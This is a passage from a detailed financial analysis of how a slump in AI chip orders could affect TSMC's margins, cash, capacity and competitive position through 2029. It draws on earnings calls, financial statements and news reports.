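In April, Haas Liu of Bank of America asked which products justified the expansion, and Wei answered that they were still HPC and AI. These fabs will open four to six years after the node entered production, when TSMC would not normally be adding capacity for it. They therefore depend more on AI demand than the node's original capacity does, since TSMC built that capacity partly for phones.

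TSMC is also building 13 fabs for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six abroad. The total of 18 or 19 is closer to the nearly 20 fabs under construction in 张's transcript than to the nearly 25 projects in the summary above it.

The largest pledge is $265 billion for Arizona, including $100 billion that TSMC added in July. The total is more than four times the whole company's 2026 budget. Wei said TSMC had no firm schedule for the new money and that the pace would depend on the market and on customers. The pledge is therefore what TSMC would like to invest if demand holds, and much of it has not yet been spent.

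TSMC has not given a budget for 2027. 张 reported forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion among analysts surveyed by Bloomberg. If TSMC spent $75 billion in both 2027 and 2028, its total for 2026 through 2028 would be about $212 billion, more than double the total for the previous three years.

### Why profit falls faster than revenue

A fab costs almost as much to run at 80% of capacity as at 100%, because most of the cost is equipment that TSMC has already bought. TSMC spreads that cost over the equipment's working life as depreciation, and the charge stays the same when the fab processes fewer wafers. The fab also needs most of its engineers and technicians even when it isn't full.

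TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) put production costs at NT$383 billion. Depreciation made up 40% of that and staff 19%. The rest includes materials, which vary with output, and items such as maintenance, which vary less. If about half of the rest is fixed, roughly 80% of production costs are fixed.

The following illustration applies that assumption to a 20% fall in wafers sold, with prices and operating expenses (mostly research) unchanged. It is not a forecast. Amounts are in billions of Taiwan dollars.

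| | First quarter of 2026 | After a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,134 | 907 |
| Fixed production costs | 306 | 306 |
| Variable production costs | 77 | 61 |
| Gross profit | 751 | 540 |
| Operating expenses, net | 92 | 92 |
| Operating profit | 659 | 447 |
| Gross margin | 66.2% | 59.5% |

Revenue falls by NT$227 billion but costs fall by only NT$15 billion, so operating profit falls by NT$212 billion, or 32%. Each 1% of lost revenue reduces operating profit by about 1.6%. TSMC's margins were similar in the third quarter, so the same ratio applies to that quarter's larger revenue.

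The next table varies both assumptions. Each cell gives the gross margin and then the change in operating profit.

| Fall in revenue | 60% of costs fixed | 80% fixed | All fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0%, −15% | 63.2%, −16% | 62.5%, −17% |
| 20% | 61.2%, −30% | 59.5%, −32% | 57.8%, −34% |
| 30% | 57.6%, −45% | 54.7%, −48% | 51.8%, −52% |

The share of production costs that is fixed makes little difference, because these costs are only a third of TSMC's revenue and most of each lost dollar would have been gross profit. High margins also keep TSMC far from a loss. A foundry with a gross margin of 30% and an operating margin of 20% would lose 86% of its operating profit in the same 20% fall in revenue.

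Prices matter more than the split between fixed and variable costs. A 20% price cut with no change in volume saves no production costs, so its effect is the same as in the last column. If volume fell 20% and prices also fell 10%, revenue would drop 28%, gross margin would be 55%, and operating profit would fall 46%. A slump deep enough to leave fabs empty would probably put some pressure on prices, because the shortage that supports them would be over.

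### The cost of fabs not yet in use

First-quarter costs understate the risk because they leave out depreciation on fabs that TSMC has paid for but not started using. At the end of March, equipment under installation and construction in progress stood at NT$1,742 billion, or about $54 billion, almost double the figure a year earlier. That was more than the NT$1,436 billion remaining book value of TSMC's machinery in operation.

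TSMC's recent figures show this delay. According to its *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*, capital spending rose 33% in Taiwan dollars in 2025, but depreciation rose only 4%. In the first quarter of 2026, depreciation was 6% lower than a year earlier, but in January TSMC had forecast a high-teens percentage increase for the full year, mainly because of the 2-nanometer node. If the increase is 18%, depreciation would average about NT$213 billion a quarter for the rest of 2026, 30% above the first-quarter level.

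Haas Liu noted that some of the equipment TSMC began using for 3-nanometer production in late 2022 would be fully depreciated by 2027, which suggests a life of about five years. Spread over five years, NT$1,742 billion comes to NT$87 billion a quarter, more than half of first-quarter depreciation. Depreciation would actually rise by less than that, because buildings last longer than equipment and TSMC will finish writing off older tools.

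If depreciation in production costs rose by half and revenue fell 20% from its first-quarter level, gross margin would be about 51% instead of 59.5%, and operating profit would fall 44% instead of 32%.

TSMC aims for a gross margin of at least 56% "through the cycle", meaning in weak years as well as strong ones. With first-quarter costs, revenue could fall about 27% before the margin dropped below 56%. With the higher depreciation, a fall of about 10% would push the margin below that level.

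Flat AI revenue could also hurt TSMC's margins, though less than a fall would. The company is planning on revenue growth of nearly 25% a year. If it increased its fixed production costs by 20% in expectation of that growth but revenue stayed level, gross margin would fall to about 61% and operating profit would fall 9%.

### From AI orders to total revenue

How far total revenue falls depends on three things:

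fall in revenue = AI share of revenue × cut in AI orders × part of the freed capacity that stays empty.

The table below is for the case where nothing else fills the capacity, so the last factor is 1. Each cell gives the fall in TSMC's revenue and then the fall in operating profit, using the 1.6 ratio.

| AI share of TSMC's revenue | Orders fall by a quarter | Orders fall by half | Orders fall by three-quarters |
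|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5%, 8% | 10%, 16% | 15%, 24% |
| 33% | 8%, 13% | 17%, 27% | 25%, 40% |
| 45% | 11%, 18% | 23%, 36% | 34%, 54% |

The first row is close to the estimated share of accelerators alone in early 2026. The second also includes the CPUs and networking chips in AI data centers, and the third is near the upper estimate of that wider share in the third quarter. The second and third rows better show the effect of a general fall in AI spending, because a cloud company that cancels a data center stops buying all of these chips.

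If AI made up a third of TSMC's revenue, AI orders would have to fall 60% to cut total revenue by 20%. If AI made up 45%, they would have to fall 44%. A drop in accelerator orders alone could cut revenue that much only if customers stopped buying accelerators almost completely.

After such a fall, TSMC's revenue in this illustration would be NT$907 billion and its operating profit NT$447 billion, both still above the NT$839 billion and NT$407 billion it reported for the first quarter of 2025. TSMC's greater difficulty would be that it has since committed itself to a much larger set of factories.

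### The downturn of 2023

TSMC last went through a sharp fall in the chip downturn of 2023. The change from the last quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2023 was close in size to the one in the illustration.

| | Fourth quarter of 2022 | Second quarter of 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | NT$626 billion | NT$481 billion | −23% |
| Gross margin | 62.2% | 54.1% | −8.1 points |
| Operating profit | NT$325 billion | NT$202 billion | −38% |

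Operating profit fell about 1.6 times as fast as revenue, roughly in line with the illustration. Production costs fell only about 7%. If prices held, roughly 70% of those costs were effectively fixed, so the 80% assumption may be slightly too high.

This was an imperfect test because part of the fall came from the usual weak season for phones, the Taiwan dollar had strengthened, and TSMC was bearing the early costs of 3-nanometer production before the node brought in much revenue. Similar startup costs would probably recur in an AI slump, because TSMC almost always has a new node starting up.

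The decline over the full year was milder. Revenue fell 9% in US dollars, from $75.9 billion in 2022 to $69.3 billion in 2023, and gross margin fell from 59.6% to 54.4%. Revenue passed its 2022 level in 2024, but gross margin was 56.1% that year and did not recover until 2025, when it reached 59.9%.

The recovery is the part of this episode least likely to repeat. In 2023, AI brought in only about 6% of TSMC's revenue, but it was growing fast while demand for phones and PCs was weak. AI chips then supplied much of the growth that filled TSMC's fabs again. If falling AI orders caused a slump, TSMC would need another product to supply that growth, from a larger base.

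### Other uses for the capacity

TSMC can move some production between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer nodes, which together brought in 71% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It has been converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer wafers. Wendell Huang has listed this flexibility among the reasons for the company's high margins.

Converting tools between nodes helps most when one node is short of orders and another has too many. AI accelerators use both 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer wafers, so a fall in AI orders would leave both nodes with spare capacity, and conversion would achieve little. TSMC has not included the 2-nanometer node in this arrangement.

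If AI orders fell, other customers would quickly buy some of the freed capacity. Phone processors and CPUs use the same advanced nodes as AI chips, and in January Wei said TSMC was struggling to supply its phone customers as well.

Phones are too small a market to take all the capacity that would be freed if AI orders halved. If AI made up a third of TSMC's third-quarter revenue, it brought in about $15.6 billion, and halving that would free capacity worth $7.8 billion a quarter. TSMC's smartphone revenue was $9.8 billion, so it would have to grow 80% to fill the gap. If it grew 31%, as it did in the year to early 2026, it would add $3 billion and fill about two-fifths of the gap. TSMC's total revenue would then fall about 10% instead of 17%, and operating profit about 16% instead of 27%.

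An AI slump might help phone sales, because memory prices would probably fall if AI companies bought less. But the benefit would take time to reach TSMC, and much of it would go to cheap devices with chips made on older nodes.

CPU orders offer TSMC less protection against a fall in AI orders than they appear to. Demand for CPUs rose in 2026 largely because AI agents need them, so many of those orders would disappear along with orders for accelerators. Demand for processors for ordinary servers and PCs depends less on AI, but its size is unknown.

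The backlog offers some protection too. If demand for 3-nanometer and newer chips exceeds supply by 30% to 50%, as Robert Sanders suggested, orders could fall by between 23% and 33% before any of that capacity stood empty:

1 − 1/1.3 = 23% and 1 − 1/1.5 = 33%.

This probably overstates how much the backlog protects TSMC. Customers who expect a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need, and they can withdraw those extra requests as soon as supply improves. The gap will also narrow as the new fabs open, so the backlog protects TSMC better against a slump in 2027 than in 2029.

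Packaging lines have the fewest other uses. TSMC built most of its CoWoS capacity for AI chips, and a phone processor does not need it. Packaging capacity was so short in July that Wei welcomed competing services, because they let customers package more of TSMC's wafers. In a slump, however, TSMC could take that work back, so outside packaging companies might lose orders before TSMC did.

### Cash and customer deposits

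TSMC held NT$4.0 trillion, or $126 billion, in cash and marketable securities at the end of September 2026. Its bonds and bank loans came to about NT$1.06 trillion, or $33 billion, at the end of March. The cash alone would pay for two years of capital spending at the 2026 rate.

TSMC would not have to rely on its savings alone, because its operations would still bring in cash. In 2025 they generated NT$2.27 trillion. In the first nine months of 2026 they generated NT$2.4 trillion, an annual rate of about NT$3.2 trillion. Suppose a slump reduced the inflow to its 2025 level, a fall of nearly 30%, while TSMC kept spending $62 billion a year on factories and paid the 2026 dividend of NT$24 a share. Using an exchange rate of 31.8, the annual shortfall would be

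1.97 + 0.62 − 2.27 = NT$0.32 trillion,

or about $10 billion. TSMC could cover that for many years. The cash makes a financial crisis at TSMC very unlikely, and it would let the company keep building through a slump, but it would do nothing to fill empty fabs or restore margins.

Unpaid bills are a smaller risk. Customers owed TSMC NT$358 billion at the end of March, roughly a month's sales, and its ten largest customers owed 84% of that. Most of this debt has no collateral. But payment is normally due within about 30 days, and only about 5% of the balance was late, nearly all of it by less than a month.

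Some customers have also paid TSMC deposits to reserve capacity. These totaled NT$150 billion (about $4.7 billion) at the end of March 2026, less than 8% of the year's capital budget. They had fallen from NT$253 billion a year earlier, even though the shortage had worsened. TSMC is therefore paying for its expansion mainly with its own money, and the deposits shift little of the risk to customers.

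The accounts give little reason to treat even this sum as compensation for canceled orders. Once a customer has met the terms of its agreement, TSMC either refunds the deposit or deducts it from the customer's bills. The accounts do not name these customers or explain what happens to the deposit if one buys less than it promised.

### Slowing construction

TSMC can also delay unfinished fabs, and the flexible schedule in Arizona makes that easier. A building without equipment costs much less than a working fab, so TSMC could finish the buildings and wait to equip them until demand returned.

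TSMC used this option cautiously in 2023, when it cut capital spending by one-sixth, from about $36 billion to about $30 billion. Spending stayed near that level in 2024. A similar cut from $62 billion would save about $10 billion a year, roughly the cash shortfall in the example above. It would not recover the $54 billion already invested in unfinished plant at the end of March.

Government support limits TSMC's freedom to delay construction abroad. Its subsidiaries in the United States, Japan, Germany and China have received grants, worth NT$76 billion across the group in 2025, under agreements that set construction timelines and other conditions. A long delay could put some of that money at risk.

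Delaying construction would also reduce later supply. If TSMC stopped work on a fab in 2027 and AI orders recovered a year later, it could again be short of capacity until 2030 or beyond. Customers would then have more reason to turn to Samsung or Intel. That risk is one reason TSMC might keep building through a short slump, even if its margins fell.

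## Whether AI spending will last

AI spending will probably stay high through 2027. Demand for advanced chips still exceeds what TSMC can make, and the largest buyers have committed to years of data-center construction. The evidence is much weaker for 2028 and 2029, when many of the fabs TSMC is now paying for will open. By then the buyers will need either much larger returns from AI or lenders willing to keep financing the difference between what they spend and what they earn.

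### From cloud budgets to wafers

Most of the money comes from four cloud companies, which earn it from advertising, online shopping, software and renting out computing power. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic pay some of that rent, partly from subscriptions and partly with investors' money. The cloud companies buy servers full of accelerators, mostly Nvidia's, and Nvidia pays TSMC for wafers and packaging. For a custom chip such as Google's TPU, much of the money reaches TSMC through Broadcom.

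Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives these plans for the year's capital spending:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| Total | up to about $740 billion |

The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, so their plans would increase spending by up to 80%. The money also pays for buildings, power equipment and, at Amazon, warehouses.

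If AI makes up 35% to 45% of TSMC's forecast 2026 revenue of $176 billion, it will bring in $62 billion to $79 billion. That is equal to 8% to 11% of what the four companies plan to spend. Their spending accounts for only part of that revenue, because Oracle, CoreWeave, governments and others also buy AI chips.

Nvidia keeps much more of the revenue from its sales than TSMC receives. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers, and net income of $65.3 billion. TSMC received about 11% of Nvidia's sales in 2025. If AI demand fell, TSMC could do little to revive it by charging less. If TSMC cut its prices by 20% and Nvidia passed on the whole saving, Nvidia's products would become about 2% cheaper.

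The cloud companies have also committed to spending in later years. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) cites Bloomberg's count of these commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so it is a poor guide to chip orders. A company with a 15-year lease must keep paying rent, but it can wait an extra year to replace its old accelerators. But a new data center earns nothing without chips, so the tenant has a strong reason to fill it the first time.

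According to the same article, the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means their capital spending exceeds the cash their businesses generate. They have to cover the difference with savings or borrowing. The spending reduces profit more slowly than it reduces cash. If a company pays $60 billion for servers and writes them off over six years, its cash falls by $60 billion at once, but its profit falls by only $10 billion a year.

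Even flat budgets would be a problem for TSMC, because its forecasts assume growth. Accelerators brought it about $22 billion in 2025, or 5.4% of what the four companies spent that year. The upper part of TSMC's January forecast implies about $120 billion in 2029. At the same ratio, that would require capital spending of

$120 billion / 5.4% = $2.2 trillion

a year, three times the 2026 plans. Spending would have to grow about 45% a year for three more years. Other buyers could supply part of that, and the ratio could rise if TSMC charged more or if chips took up a larger part of data-center budgets. But budgets that already exceed cash flow at two of the four companies would still have to grow a great deal.

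### TSMC's checks on demand

Wei was nervous about a bubble, so he spent three or four months talking to customers and to all the cloud companies, he said on TSMC's January call. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses and financial returns. One said AI had helped its social media business gain users. Wei also checked the companies' finances and concluded that the companies were "very rich".

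The cloud companies wanted TSMC to build more, so they had a reason to reassure Wei, and the evidence they showed him is not public. His conclusion that they are rich is also dated. Alphabet and Meta are still very profitable, but their free cash flow is negative, so they depend more on lenders and savings than his conclusion suggests.

As one example, Wei cited a productivity gain of 1% or 2% from using AI in TSMC's fabs. That much extra output would be worth roughly $2 billion to $4 billion a year at TSMC's 2026 revenue. This is a real return to a user of AI, but few companies have factories where a 1% improvement is worth so much.

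Electricity was another worry. A cloud company told Wei that it had begun planning its power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck. That planning began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so it is unlikely to have allowed for AI on its present scale. TSMC also looked into supplies of turbines, server racks and cooling systems, and Wei reported no problems.

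On TSMC's July call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked how the company avoided making chips before the data centers for them were ready. Wei said TSMC checked the buildings, their locations and the racks to make sure its chips did not end up in inventory. In October, according to 张's transcript, he added that TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centers, with good results.

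These visits are better evidence than a buyer's assurances, because TSMC can see whether a site has power. They mainly help predict chip demand over the next year or two. A half-built data center will need chips soon, but whether its owner orders a second set in 2029 depends on how much the first set earns.

TSMC then makes its own estimate of demand, because Wei thinks the total of customers' forecasts is inaccurate even though each forecast is sincere. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* that in October this estimate still exceeded supply after TSMC had considered power, construction and customers' finances. The company had seen no sign of slowing demand and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

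Wei is less certain about later years. In January, when Hariharan asked whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row, he said he did not know, though AI demand looked endless to him. In July he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but was "not very sure" whether it would dip before then.

Supply will also grow quickly. In July, Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs cited a TSMC chart showing capacity for the 2-nanometer family growing about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would nearly triple it. Wei replied that the plan was now bigger. The shortage at that node would last until 2028 only if demand tripled too.

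Doubts about AI spending had become a political matter in Taiwan by late November. DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reports that Premier Cho Jung-tai met financial and industry leaders on November 23 to strengthen confidence in the economy. Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president who also chairs Taiwan's semiconductor industry association, told them that short-term swings had not changed the industry's growth trend. His statement adds little to what TSMC had said in October, but the meeting is a sign of how much Taiwan's economy now depends on AI orders.

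### Returns that lag spending

The main doubt is whether AI will earn enough to pay for the data centers. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, estimated the annual revenue this would take. He doubled Nvidia's annual data-center revenue, because chips make up only about half the cost of an AI data center. He then doubled the result so that the companies selling AI services could earn a 50% gross margin. This gave $600 billion, far more than AI companies were earning in 2024.

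Nvidia's data-center revenue has since reached about $108 billion a quarter, or $431 billion a year. The same calculation now gives

$431 billion × 2 × 2 = $1.7 trillion.

That revenue can arrive over the chips' working lives, which last several years. But if purchases continue at the same rate, several years' worth of chips will be running at once, and together they will have to bring in about $1.7 trillion a year. Custom chips such as the TPU would add to the total.

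Cahn's test is too strict in one respect, because it misses real gains from AI that companies report as advertising revenue. Meta and Google use accelerators to choose advertisements and improve their existing products. The social media company that Wei mentioned was describing a return of this kind. Outsiders cannot separate these gains from what the company would have earned anyway, so published accounts cannot settle the argument.

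Cloud companies also pay chipmakers on shipment but earn nothing from the chips until the data center has power, as Sean (2026) points out in *TSMC's record October*, an article in the newsletter Second Order. An accelerator with a useful life of five years loses a tenth of its earning time if it waits six months for electricity.

Borrowing makes the wait for returns on AI spending riskier. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. It expected about half of the money to come from outside the companies building it, mostly as debt. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had warned in October that share prices of AI-focused technology companies looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp fall had increased.

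Interest rates matter more when so much of the money is borrowed. 박 lists higher rates among the causes of the October selloff in chip shares, along with doubts about returns, worries about funding and calls to slow AI development. If borrowing becomes expensive, a cloud company with a large advertising business can keep building, but a company such as CoreWeave, which has few other sources of money, may have to stop.

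### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money for AI chips comes from companies that sell them. In October 2025, for example, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installed AMD's accelerators and AMD's share price rose. OpenAI can sell the shares to help pay for the chips. AMD gains a large customer, and its existing shareholders in effect pay part of the cost of OpenAI's chips.

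Such deals make demand harder to judge. Suppose a chip designer invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the designer's accelerators. The designer reports $10 billion in sales, and at Nvidia's ratio TSMC receives about $1.1 billion. TSMC's revenue is real, but the designer funded the order itself. If the developer later finds paying users, the investment has only brought the purchase forward. Otherwise, the orders will stop when the designer stops investing.

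Around 2000, Lucent and other telecom equipment makers lent money to young network companies so that they could buy equipment. When many of those companies failed, the suppliers lost both the loans and the customers. Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was and could absorb larger losses without going bankrupt, but it would still lose the orders.

TSMC does not take part in this financing. In July, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research asked whether it might invest in the companies that ultimately buy AI chips, as some of its customers do. Wei said TSMC had made no such arrangements so far because its current model was working well. If a financed buyer fails, TSMC could lose future orders, but it has no money in that buyer to lose.

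### Orders inflated by the shortage

In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang called the over-ordering that shortages encourage a "rationing game". When a supplier divides scarce goods in proportion to orders, customers can get more by ordering more, so the supplier can no longer tell how much of the demand is real.

Suppose three customers each need 100 wafers and a foundry can make 240. Real demand is 25% above supply. If each customer orders 150 to get a larger share, orders total 450, and demand appears to be 88% above supply. Once the foundry can make 300 wafers, every customer can get what it needs, and orders drop by a third even though real demand hasn't changed. A foundry that had built capacity for 450 wafers would have a third of its lines idle.

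At TSMC's June shareholders' meeting, Wei called the year's growth "insane", and Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* that the company was speeding up its expansion to avoid becoming the bottleneck. In January, Wei said that cloud companies were contacting TSMC directly to request capacity, even though their chip designers normally place the orders. Buyers do this when they need the chips, but also when they fear a competitor will get them first, so some of the demand in 2026 could come from that fear.

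TSMC has more protection against inflated orders than a maker of standard parts. A customer can order the same memory chip from two suppliers and later cancel one order, but Samsung cannot make an accelerator designed for TSMC's 3-nanometer node without a long and costly redesign. Customers therefore have little opportunity to order the same chip twice. TSMC also knows its customers' product plans several years ahead and can compare their orders with the data centers under construction.

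Two chip designers competing to supply the same data center can still each order enough wafers for all of it. Customers could make their orders more credible by paying in advance, but their deposits at TSMC have fallen. The current gap between demand and supply is therefore probably exaggerated, though nobody outside TSMC can measure by how much.

### Power and construction

Even a well-funded cloud company can install chips only as fast as it can get buildings and electricity. In October, Laura Chen of Citigroup asked how TSMC weighed limits on power and funding, along with shortages of high-bandwidth memory, packaging materials and lasers for networking. She also asked what the company would do if these delays left the industry with too many chips. An AI data center needs everything on her list at once, so if one item is missing, extra supplies of the others are of no immediate use.

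A shortage of electricity could make chip orders slump even while demand for AI services was growing. Buyers would let chips pile up, then postpone new orders until they had used them. TSMC's site visits should give it some warning, but it could not quickly change the output of fabs it had already built.

Scarce electricity also has a benefit for TSMC, because it makes efficient chips more valuable. TSMC expects chips made on A14 to use 25% to 30% less power than 2-nanometer chips at the same speed. With a fixed power supply for its processors, a data center could then run

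1 / 0.75 = 1.33 to 1 / 0.70 = 1.43

times as much computing, or 33% to 43% more. The gain for the whole site would be smaller, since memory and networking also use power. But an owner who cannot get a larger grid connection has a good reason to replace old chips with new ones, and those replacements would come from TSMC's most expensive nodes.

### Customer concentration

Fontanelli also asked in July about TSMC's dependence on a few customers. He thought its exposure to its top five customers was becoming the largest in its history. TSMC publishes figures for its ten largest customers but not for its top five, so outsiders cannot check this exactly. Nvidia's rise to nearly a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025 makes the concern reasonable.

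Wei said he was not concerned and was happy to see customers grow. He disputed that only the big ones were growing, saying that many new companies were joining the AI industry.

New customers protect TSMC if any one chip designer fails or loses market share. If Google buys fewer Nvidia accelerators and more of its own TPUs, TSMC loses orders from Nvidia but gains them from Broadcom. TSMC also makes chips for both Nvidia and AMD, so it keeps the business if AMD takes sales from Nvidia.

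A general fall in AI spending is different, because Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all depend on the same few buyers. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If orders from each of n equally large customers typically vary by s percent a year, and the correlation between any two customers is r, total orders typically vary by

s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r).

A correlation of 0 means customers' orders move independently, and 1 means they always move together. The table uses an illustrative value of 30% for s.

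| Number of customers | Variation if orders are independent | Variation if the correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 21% | 28% |
| 10 | 9% | 27% |

Having ten customers instead of one removes more than two-thirds of the risk if their orders are independent, but only about a tenth if the orders have a correlation of 0.8. The correlation among TSMC's AI customers is unknown, but it is probably high during a slump, when the cloud companies would be cutting their budgets together.

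Wei therefore answered only part of Fontanelli's question. New AI companies would reduce the larger risk if their money came from different sources. In January, Wei mentioned growing use of AI by consumers, businesses and governments. A government that builds its own data center may keep spending when technology shares fall, but a new AI developer that relies on venture capital and rented cloud servers probably won't.

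### Rival foundries

TSMC could also lose orders even if AI spending keeps growing. Samsung and Intel want its customers, and the capacity shortage gives those customers a reason to look elsewhere. On TSMC's April call, Hariharan noted that Tesla, a TSMC customer, had signed a deal with Samsung, and suggested that customers were leaving mainly because of the shortage. Wei replied that Tesla was still a customer and that TSMC was building new fabs as fast as it could.

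When asked about competition, Wei usually says there are "no shortcuts". He said in January that a customer needs two or three years to learn to use an advanced process and design a chip for it, and then another one or two years to reach high output. In July he contrasted this with buying milk, where a dissatisfied shopper can go to the next store.

If a customer chose Samsung or Intel in early 2026, most of the effect on TSMC's revenue would come between 2029 and 2031. Strong sales in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that TSMC is keeping its customers.

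Samsung has money to invest because the AI boom has made its memory business very profitable. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley raised this in July. He also asked whether rivals might buy more of the machines needed for advanced chips, since ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, was expanding production for 2028. Wei answered that money helps but technology, manufacturing and customers' trust matter more. TSMC's long lead supports his view, although a rival with large profits can afford to keep trying for years.

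Intel has political support in the United States, and Chan said in January that President Trump had mentioned possible partnerships between Intel and two of TSMC's main customers, Nvidia and Apple. But Intel is short of capacity after canceling fabs in three countries, according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). The shortage limits how many orders Intel can take in the next few years, and it shows the risk to TSMC of cutting construction too sharply in a slump.

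Intel's best chance to take business from TSMC may be in advanced packaging. Its EMIB technology connects chips through small silicon bridges set into the base of the package, and Chan said some AI customers were considering it for very large designs. A customer could have TSMC make the wafers and Intel package the chips. TSMC would then lose packaging revenue but keep the wafer business, which brings in about 85% of its sales.

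In July, Haas Liu of Bank of America asked whether packaging could become Intel's way into the wafer business. Wei said the two businesses were separate, and that otherwise the packaging company ASE would also compete in wafers. The comparison is imperfect because Intel has advanced chip fabs and ASE doesn't. A customer that already trusts Intel with its packaging might find it easier to try Intel's wafers.

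The newest rival is Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX plan to build in Texas. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* (2026) puts the initial investment at $16.8 billion, about a quarter of TSMC's capital budget for 2026. Musk has money and a guaranteed customer in his own companies, but he has never run an advanced fab.

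By October it was unclear whether Terafab would compete with TSMC or work with it. *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (Shilov, 2026) reported on October 7 that Musk wanted to run the factory himself but had raised the idea of subletting cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where chips are made. Intel reaffirmed a deal involving its 14A process. A week later Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing the use of Terafab's capacity but insisted that TSMC run the fab, according to *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). A sublease might satisfy both men, since TSMC could operate its own lines in part of the building.

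Terafab already seems to be facing the delays Wei predicted for newcomers. Prior (2026), in *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla*, reported on December 2 that late delivery of critical equipment had led Tesla to consider Intel as a backup. No larger news outlet had confirmed this by December 5. If the report is true, the delays could lead to some orders for Intel before any for TSMC.

For the rest of the decade, a slowdown in AI spending is a bigger risk to TSMC than its rivals are. If accelerator revenue grew 53% a year after 2025, it would reach $120 billion in 2029, and TSMC would still earn $108 billion if rivals took a tenth of it. If rivals took nothing but revenue grew 40% a year, TSMC would earn only about $85 billion. Both risks could also occur together, because Samsung, Intel and perhaps Terafab plan to add capacity at about the same time as TSMC, and in a slump they would have a strong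 incentive to cut prices to fill it.
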